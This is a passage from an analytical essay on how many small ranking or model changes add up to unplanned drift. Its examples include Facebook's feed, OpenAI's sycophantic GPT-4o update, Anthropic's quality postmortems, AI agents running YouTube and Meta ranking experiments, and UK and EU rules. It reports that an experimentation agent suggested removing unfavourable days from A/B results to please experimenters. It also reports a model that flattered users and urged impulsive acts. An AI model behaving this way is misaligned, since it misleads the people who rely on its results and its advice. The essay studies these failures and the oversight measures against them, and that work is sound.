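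People rarely used the angry button, which makes the lack of any effect on activity less surprising. A 2020 document recorded 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At four points per reaction, anger supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources, and an even smaller share when comments and other emojis are included. A weight can therefore greatly affect the posts that make people angry while barely changing a company-wide total.

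Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including content with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find some way to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. His description matches the record fairly well. It also means that the company repaired problems after they appeared, and that each repair needed its own approval.

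In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a statement in which the company presents these tests as consistent with its 2018 goal. Backstrom told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had made a similar argument in 2020.

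### The missing log and the missing total

Showing that small launches caused the 2017 decline would require a dated list of the ranking launches before it, with each one's measured effect on comments and personal posts. The leaked documents don't amount to such a list. By June 2023, Gizmodo had published about 180 of the more than 1,300 documents, judging by the additions in its changelog, and only three titles in its directory carry the label "[LAUNCH]". The collection is probably also uneven, because Haugen worked on civic integrity, and a colleague on a video or notifications team might have saved quite different files.

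The records also don't include a measurement of the launches' total effect. The minimal integrity holdout compared users with and without certain quality terms, so it doesn't measure everything that changed between, for example, 2014 and 2017. The directory lists a survey of a "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", which Cameron and colleagues describe as part of an internal experiment after the company adjusted MSI in mid-2018. Facebook may therefore have measured the combined effect of some launches. Hagey and Horwitz, Metz, and Merrill and Oremus give no such figure, and a holdout that started in 2018 would have been too late to explain the fall in comments in 2017.

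## AI model updates and experiments run by AI agents

Companies that run AI chatbots also build new versions from many small changes. Several have published a dated account of an unwanted shift and the changes that may have caused it, which the Facebook papers don't provide. The closest parallel to ranking launches is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### Separate improvements in one model

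OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates an AI model. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals chosen and their weights shape the model's behaviour, much as predictions and their weights shape a ranking.

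OpenAI often tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one updated model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

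A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. A model can answer a question frankly or with flattery, and its reward signals score the frank answer 1.0 point higher. Three changes each reduce that lead by 0.4 points. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a standard form of reinforcement learning leads to

share of flattering answers = 1/(1 + e^(lead/β))

where β limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. With β at 0.25, the results are:

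| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 31% |
| All three | −0.2 | 69% |

Each change alone raises flattery by about 6.5 percentage points, so someone testing them separately would expect a total rise of about 20 points. Together, they raise it by 67 points, because their effects on behaviour interact even though their effects on the reward add up exactly. OpenAI hasn't published its rewards, so the example shows only that its explanation is possible.

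### A test that measured the wrong things

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The offline evaluations, which score answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

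The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

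In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's report, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' judgment. He was also surprised that OpenAI hadn't used the thumbs ratings in this way before. But in its shorter account, OpenAI describes such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches models, so the new element may have been the separate reward signal or its weight.

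Unlike a platform that launches its ranking changes one at a time, OpenAI tested all its changes together against the old model, so the test included any interactions between them. The test still missed sycophancy because nobody had chosen to measure it. In the selection model's terms, sycophancy was an untested quality, and users' approval may have risen along with it.

The incident came from a single launch and OpenAI noticed it within days, so it is not aggregate drift as defined here. Its cause also remains uncertain. Withdrawing all the changes together solved the problem but didn't show which of them caused it, and OpenAI reports no test that removed one change at a time. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

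OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

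These promises mostly address what OpenAI failed to measure or chose to overrule. They would help against a sudden change that testers can notice, but probably less against one made in small steps over several releases.

### A habit that grew over several models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such change, in which its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. This didn't look especially alarming, and a single goblin in an answer was harmless. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause.

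OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses. A reward signal designed to encourage that personality tended to favour answers with creature words. The pattern then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks reusing model-written answers as training examples reinforced the pattern.

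OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblin and gremlin mentions. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it had already learned the habit and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The habit of mentioning goblins is closer to aggregate drift than the GPT-4o incident was, because it grew over several launches and nobody had proposed it. But OpenAI traced it mainly to one reward signal, not to the combined effect of many. It was also unusually easy to investigate because uses of the word "goblin" can be counted. A gradual loss of frankness would be harder to trace because there would be no single word to search for.

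### Several causes at the same time

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more trouble identifying causes in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped that August and September. On 5 August, an error began sending 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers made the original error worse. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of that model's requests.

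Users on different platforms saw different symptoms at different rates, so their complaints didn't point to any one cause. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, and the company "lacked a clear way" to connect complaints to its recent changes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden one fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

The report shows that a company can struggle to separate a few overlapping causes even with access to its own deployment records. It isn't an example of approved changes adding up to a new objective, because the causes were bugs and no reviewer had accepted their effects as an improvement.

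A later case includes approved changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains why a programming tool seemed to have got worse:

| Date | Change | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | A bug kept removing it after work resumed |
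| 16 April | An instruction to write shorter text | Coding quality fell "in combination with other prompt changes" |

Anthropic had tested the reduced reasoning and accepted slightly lower quality in exchange for speed. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. Two unrelated experiments also made the March bug harder to reproduce.

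Anthropic investigated the instruction by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It has since promised to continue these ablation tests, run broad evaluations of every prompt change, and more gradually release changes that might reduce quality. Evaluations are much easier to run for a chatbot than for a feed, because a company can run prepared tasks on each version.

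### Agents that propose and test ranking changes

People chose the changes in these incidents, but on some ranking systems AI agents now do much of that work. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it and uses the results to decide what to try next.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at YouTube. One proposes changes to a ranking model, trains the changed versions and scores them on past data. The other chooses promising versions for live tests, assigns them traffic and stops weak experiments.

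Meta has described three systems. Its Ranking Engineer Agent improves the models that rank adverts (Meta, 2026). *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transfers techniques from one advertising model to another. *Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents GEARS, which uses past experiments to choose different ranking settings for different groups of users.

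| System | What people decide | Reported gain | Test of combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's agents | The initial idea; review of live results | Up to 0.08% in a YouTube-wide metric per change | None reported |
| Ranking Engineer Agent | The plan, computing budget and final approval | "2x" average model accuracy on six models | Offline, within one plan |
| A-MLE | Whether to continue after each stage; standard review | Up to 2.56% less prediction error on one model | Offline, within one session |
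| GEARS | The goal and limits | 0.01% to 0.37% in various metrics | None reported across policies |

The reported gains can't be compared, because Meta doesn't define "accuracy" for its Ranking Engineer Agent or give live results, and Gao and colleagues report only offline gains. Both systems search for promising combinations, but they test how well a model predicts, not what people see after many models have changed. GEARS rejects user groupings that change too much over six months, and the gains from one selected policy lasted through a one-month check, but neither safeguard measures the total effect of GEARS's policies.

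At YouTube, AI agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers run between one and ten. Wang and colleagues list seven changes to the watch page, where people play videos. The measured effects on the YouTube-wide metric add up to 0.20%, and four of the seven are statistically significant. They report no holdout to confirm the total.

Two of the seven changes altered the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model learns to maximize. In one, an agent searched user logs for useful signals and multiplied the existing formula by a new factor for whether someone was actively engaging with the site. This raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. Engineers could read the new formula, but the only human steps Wang and colleagues describe as required are supplying the idea and reviewing the metrics. A person can therefore approve a new training objective because its results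 look good, without considering the objective itself.

For the other reward change, an agent adjusted four settings using live results alone. In two weeks it found a combination that improved both main metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. However, picking the best of many live results can overstate the gain (the winner's curse), and the paper reports no repeat test with new users.

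Other developers keep people in charge of live tests. The agent in *AgentX* (2026) is not allowed to create A/B tests or start gradual rollouts automatically. In *MLE Agents* (2026), which reports a 0.23% rise in search volume, people design the objective, review the final model and control the live experiment. *EvoRec* (2026) claims to improve a model continuously "without human intervention", but this refers to the model's development and doesn't establish that software approves launches.

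### How more tests would change the theory

The earlier example had 2,000 tests a year. Agents could make it 20,000, but they don't bring any more users. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes rounds of testing that each use 10% of traffic, with an equally large control group, so only five such tests could run at once on separate users. If ten times as many tests divide the same traffic, each has a tenth of the users and about 3.2 times as much noise. With everything else in the selection model unchanged, the year looks like this:

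| | 2,000 tests | 20,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 166 | 616 |
| Recorded gain in the tested metric | +21.6% | +231% |
| True gain in the tested metric | +10.8% | +21.0% |
| Change in the untested quality | −2.2% | −4.2% |

The true gain and the unplanned loss both roughly double, but the recorded gain becomes eleven times the true gain. Nearly a quarter of the launches now lower the metric they were meant to raise, compared with about 4% before.

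A platform can avoid the extra noise by letting more tests share the same users. Ten times as many launches would then create about a hundred times as many pairs to check for interactions. Slow effects also become harder to follow, because an effect on daily users takes a month to reach half its final size, and YouTube's agents would run about 400 more experiments in that time.

In the model, each candidate is also an independent draw, but agents that learn from past successes will tend to produce similar candidates. Gao and colleagues got their strongest results by applying a technique that had worked on one model to a similar one. If 50 launches had independent side effects of 0.05% each, the total would typically be about 0.35% in one direction or the other. If all 50 had the same side effect, the total would be 2.5%. Drift could therefore be large even if the tested metric and the untested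 quality were not generally correlated.

Agents also try many versions before any live test, so changes can be selected by luck at this stage too. *AutoLR* (2026), an account of 1,586 offline evaluations that contributed to nine launch reviews, describes a failure called the "KEEP ratchet", in which noise makes a change look better, the agent adopts it as the new baseline, and the apparent progress can't be reproduced later. In a simple version, an agent tries 1,000 changes that have no real effect on the score and adopts each one that beats the best score so far. On average, it will adopt six or seven and record a gain of about 3.2 standard deviations of the noise, entirely by luck. Those changes may still affect qualities that the score doesn't measure.

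An agent may even help people misread a test. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent sometimes suggested removing days with unfavourable results, apparently to please experimenters who wanted a positive result. The developers now audit completed sessions for requests or suggestions to do this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that agents routinely calculate statistical significance but often don't check whether a test had enough data or how many comparisons came before it. *RecSys Factory* (2026) reports gains without correcting for the number of comparisons, and leaves each product team to check whether one product's gain harmed another product.

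Automation could also make drift easier to study. Wang and colleagues describe a journal, shared by YouTube's agents, that records every configuration with its offline score and any live results, including failures. Analysts need such a record to correct the winner's curse and to estimate how effects on different metrics move together. The agents could also schedule repeat tests and ablations that busy engineers would skip. However, the journal contains the metrics the agents use to choose changes, so somebody would still have to add measures of the qualities that might be getting worse.

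## Rules and company controls on the combined effect

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, already advises some platforms to keep a record covering illegal content, similar to the journal that YouTube's agents share. Staff add to the record whenever they test a change to the ranking system. How well this or any other control addresses combined effects depends on whether someone examines the total change since an earlier date or only the next launch.

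### A log of ranking tests

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out ways for services that carry users' posts to comply with the Online Safety Act 2023. One of its recommendations, measure ICU E1, covers a service if the company tests ranking changes on live users and the service has a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, such as terrorism, hate, harassment and intimate image abuse. The measure applies to services of any size, so it can cover a small forum that runs A/B tests.

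During each test, the company counts the posts that moderators judge illegal after a complaint, and records how often each one appeared and how many people saw it. The test must last long enough for complaints to arrive. The results should show whether the change would make UK users more likely to encounter illegal content "compared with the existing variant". That baseline changes with every launch, as in an ordinary A/B test. ICU E1 also sets no limit on how much worse a new version may be.

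The company keeps a log that describes each version tested and records its safety results and the decision on which version to use. Ranking staff must be able to read the log and should refer to it when planning later changes. Ofcom doesn't ask them to add up the entries, although they could often do so from a year's log.

Suppose each of 166 launches raises views of illegal posts by 0.3%, and each group in a test records 10,000 such views. If the views are independent, chance produces a typical difference of about 1.4% between the groups, so no single test would reveal the rise. But the 166 results in the launch log would add up to a rise of about 50%, with a standard error of 18 points, which is enough to cause concern. In practice the noise would be larger, because many views come from a few popular posts. On a small service with 400 views per group, the standard error of the sum would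 be about 91 points, so the log would provide very little evidence of the rise.

The selection problem from the theory section can also distort the sum. If the platform chose launches for their lucky results on sessions, the log would overstate the rise in illegal content. For this kind of harm, at least, the error would cause false alarms rather than hide a real increase.

The wording described here comes from a draft that Ofcom published in June 2026 and marks as not in force. The text in force is the code of 24 February 2025, with any amendments that have since taken effect, so details such as the list of harms may differ from those given here. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) names the February 2025 code as the version to amend. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) adds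 a further set of draft amendments, submitted on 16 November. In any version, a company that follows the code counts as complying with the related duties, but it can take other measures if it records how they meet those duties.

Some of the code's other measures look beyond a single test:

| Measure | Services covered | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| ICU A1 | Large services | Its most senior body reviews risk management every year, including the risk that remains after safety measures |
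| ICU A4 | Large services with several risks | An independent internal team checks that safety measures still work |
| ICU A5 | Large services and those with several risks | Staff track new kinds of illegal content and unusual increases in known kinds |

ICU A5 comes closest to requiring a check on the total, because staff count illegal content regardless of its cause. However, an increase counts only if it looks unusual. In the example above, views of illegal posts would grow by about 1% a week, and an analyst who compared each week with the one before might never notice. Comparing December with January would show the rise, but not whether the launches caused it.

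### When a change is significant

Companies also have a legal duty to assess the risk of illegal harm before they make any "significant change" to a service's design or operation. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026), the guidance on this duty, gives several examples that involve ranking:

- a new recommender system
- a new prediction model inside an existing one
- a change in the system's overall aim, for instance from views to viewing time
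- any change that a live test suggests may significantly affect the risk from illegal content.

Facebook's adoption of meaningful social interactions in 2018 would clearly have met this description, but the 166 launches probably would not have. The guidance exempts very minor or routine changes and contains no rule for counting small changes together. The duty also concerns the effects of "that proposed change", in the singular.

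Ofcom also considers a relatively minor change on a large service likely to have a significant impact. A strict reading could make every ranking launch count, so a company with Google's 13 launches a day would need 13 risk assessments a day. Companies therefore have good reason to class most launches as routine. Nothing in the guidance prevents a company from assessing a quarter's launches as one change. But a duty that starts with a proposed change applies only when someone plans to alter what the system optimizes, not when the alteration accumulates from launches proposed for other reasons.

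The regular review is better suited to catching accumulated changes. Ofcom recommends reviewing the whole assessment at least every 12 months. It warns that an assessment will probably go out of date even without a significant change, partly because of "incremental changes to your service". This is the clearest reference to accumulation in either Ofcom document. Failing to carry out a proper assessment can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a large company has a strong financial reason to take the review seriously.

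Even so, a review could miss a good deal of drift. Staff compare the previous assessment with any new evidence and decide whether the risk has changed. They don't have to compare the current ranker with last year's, and they must use the results of product tests only if more basic evidence, such as complaints, is insufficient. They rate the risk of each kind of illegal content as negligible, low, medium or high. A service already rated high for hate can show 50% more of it and keep the same rating. The review covers only illegal harm, so a fall in posts from friends would be outside its scope.

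The European Union's rule covers more kinds of harm. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they deploy functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include effects on elections, fundamental rights, public health and people's well-being, and companies must consider how their recommender systems influence them. A feed that has filled with political arguments could therefore belong in the assessment even if every argument is legal.

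Article 34's trigger for an extra assessment is harder to meet than Ofcom's. Its word "critical" sounds more serious than Ofcom's "significant", and a new weight in a ranking score may not count as a functionality at all. Like the UK guidance, Article 34 has no rule for adding small launches together. The yearly assessment covers their combined result because it concerns the service as it now works. But a company can describe its current risks without working out how they have changed since last year, or how much of the change its own launches caused. Companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, which would help an auditor compare one year with the next. Without an experiment, though, the auditor would still struggle to separate the effects of the launches from those of an election or a war.

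### A proposal for permanent holdouts

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, propose to make that experiment compulsory. They wrote for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, as a group of 16 that includes Sigerson, Iyer and Stray. Every platform would run a holdout continuously for 12 months or longer and start a new group each year. The holdout's version of the platform would stay as it was at the start, and the company would compare the two groups on at least three kinds of measure:

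- the share of people who still use the service daily after one, six and twelve months
- surveys or interviews about good and bad experiences
- broader harms and benefits, such as well-being or conflict, which the company defines, preferably with measures that outside researchers have validated.

Under the proposal by Moehring and colleagues, the company would publish the overall results, the size of the holdout and how it chose the people in it. It would include extra people from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users. It would not have to reveal which changes it had launched. Moehring and colleagues expect publication to change incentives, since a company will want to show that people who received its changes are more satisfied and more likely to stay. Theirs is the only proposal or rule discussed here that directly examines the combined effect of a year's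 launches.

An independent auditor would check the experiment every year. The auditor would inspect the make-up of the holdout and the systems each group uses, because a company could make its launches look better than they are by neglecting the holdout's models.

The holdout reduces a platform's sessions only slightly, though companies may object to the loss. In the year of 166 launches, the true gain in sessions reaches 10.8% by the end, so a person in the holdout misses about 5.4% on average. If 1% of users are in it, the platform loses about 0.05% of its sessions that year, slightly less than the gain from one average launch. Keeping old code working for a year may well cost more than the lost sessions, though that depends on the company's software.

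Surveys need far more people. Moehring and colleagues suggest that the holdout should be able to detect a one-point difference if metrics typically move by a few percentage points in a year. If about half of users are satisfied, the company needs roughly 20,000 answers from the holdout for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall in satisfaction. If only 2% of people respond, it has to ask almost a million. That is a small share of Facebook's users but a tenth of the users of a service with 10 million, so a smaller company might have to accept a less precise survey.

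Withholding improvements from people for a year also raises an ethical problem. The proposal exempts changes that aim specifically to reduce direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue, such as a fix that reduces suicidal thoughts, so both groups receive them. The engagement condition stops a company from labelling ordinary growth work as safety, but it can also exclude a real safety fix. A filter that catches more scams might keep people on the app longer, and on a strict reading the holdout group would have to wait a year for it. Comparing the two groups also can't reveal the side effects of exempt changes, because those changes affect both groups equally.

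The results might also omit the quality that had drifted, because the company defines its own measures of harm. It could publish figures for satisfaction and conflict without counting posts from friends. Researchers found a political effect in Twitter's holdout only because they could examine detailed records years later. The proposal would be considerably stronger if an auditor had the power to request new comparisons from stored records.

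Moehring and colleagues also propose that platforms publish a representative sample of the public posts that people see in a typical session, with details such as how much comes from accounts a user follows. These samples would help capture how people change what they post in response to ranking, which a holdout misses. In the earlier example of a feed filling with arguments, comparing samples from January and December would show the full rise. The samples can't identify the cause, so they are most useful alongside a holdout. Moehring and colleagues recommend this requirement for countries other than the United States, because US law on companies' speech rights could block it.

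They also propose publishing the weights in the ranking score, each multiplied by the standard deviation of its signal. In the earlier Pinterest example, a list of raw weights would have shown no change, but the adjusted weight on the main score would have doubled. To protect trade secrets, companies would publish only the quartile of each weight, so outsiders would miss most gradual changes. The companies' own engineers could track the exact figures with almost no extra work.

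### A yearly limit on losses

Even without a law requiring it, a company could limit the combined effect of its launches by setting a loss budget, which is the most that launches may lower a guardrail metric in a year. None of the companies discussed here has published such a budget, so its merits have to be judged by calculation.

Suppose a platform allows a yearly fall of 1% in posts from friends and makes 166 launches. An equal share for each launch is about 0.006%, while a test in the theory section had noise of 0.05%, about eight times as much. The table shows what happens if the company tries to enforce the limit in different ways:

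| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Test each launch against its own share | Each test needs about 425 times as many users |
| Deduct every measured loss from the budget | About 50 harmless launches use it up |
| Add up measured gains and losses | The total has noise of 0.64 points, and selection can distort it |
| Compare everyone with a holdout of 200,000 people | The total has noise of about 0.22 points |

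Deducting every measured loss from the budget mostly penalizes launches for chance results. A launch with no real effect shows a loss half the time, and the average deduction over all such launches is 0.02%. Fifty of these launches would use up the budget without removing any posts from friends. Counting gains as well avoids this, but selection can then make a real loss look like a gain. The company therefore has to measure the combined effect directly.

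The company also has to act before the measured loss reaches 1%, because the true loss may be larger than the estimate. With noise of 0.22 points, it can be 95% confident that the true fall is below 1% if the measured fall is no more than about 0.63%. If the launches have done no harm, a check against this threshold gives a false alarm about once in 400 times. In the year described in the theory section, with launches spread evenly and effects that appear at once, the fall would reach 0.63% in mid-April and 1% in mid-June. If the effects appeared slowly, both dates would be later, and some of the loss from launches made before the alarm would appear only after it.

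The alarm wouldn't show which launches were responsible, but the company could respond without knowing. It could reject changes that measurably reduce posts from friends until the total recovers, or look for changes that bring those posts back. Managers could also decide that 11% more sessions are worth the loss and raise the limit. The trade might then go ahead as before, but a named person would have considered and approved it.

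How much decline a budget permits depends on the baseline. Facebook's product teams reportedly started new cumulative holdouts every half-year. A 1% limit that restarted with each holdout would allow a fall of nearly 10% over five years. To prevent this, the company can fix a starting date, add up the results of successive holdouts from that date, and set a multi-year limit as well as an annual one.

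If the company is only concerned with what people see, it can keep an old baseline more easily by saving January's scoring formula and regularly applying it to the posts now available, without showing anyone the result. If the old formula would put six posts from friends in a typical top twenty and the current one puts four there, the formula has shifted away from friends' posts. This comparison uses no traffic and has little noise. It can't show how people would react to the older ranking, and if it uses current predictions, it misses drift in the models that produce them.

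### Old launches and users' answers

Periodic ablation tests, which remove part of a system to measure its effect, cover more than the next change but less than the combined effect of all changes. Meta measured one Instagram ranking term again after weeks of retuning, and Anthropic has promised to keep testing the lines in its prompts. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch, by contrast, applies to the next release.

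Testing old launches one at a time would rarely explain drift, because the average launch in the theory section had far too small an effect to detect. Removing a whole quarter's launches together would restore about 0.55%, or eleven times the noise of an ordinary test, so the company could then narrow its search to that quarter. This works best soon after the quarter ends, before later code depends on those launches.

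Surveys can reveal harms that never appear in logs of clicks or complaints. Meta has used one called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework to ask minors about hate speech, unwanted sexual advances and other harms. According to Moehring and colleagues, the findings became public only through litigation with state attorneys general. Independent projects such as the Neely Social Media Index now ask users similar questions.

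A repeated survey measures the total experience, including the effects of launches that interacted and authors who adapted. Its results are also affected by the news and by changes in who uses the service and who answers. Asking a holdout group the same questions removes much of that confusion. But a company also has to decide beforehand which answers would make it stop or reverse launches. Facebook had users' complaints from its own surveys in 2018, but two years later a drop in MSI could still block a fix.
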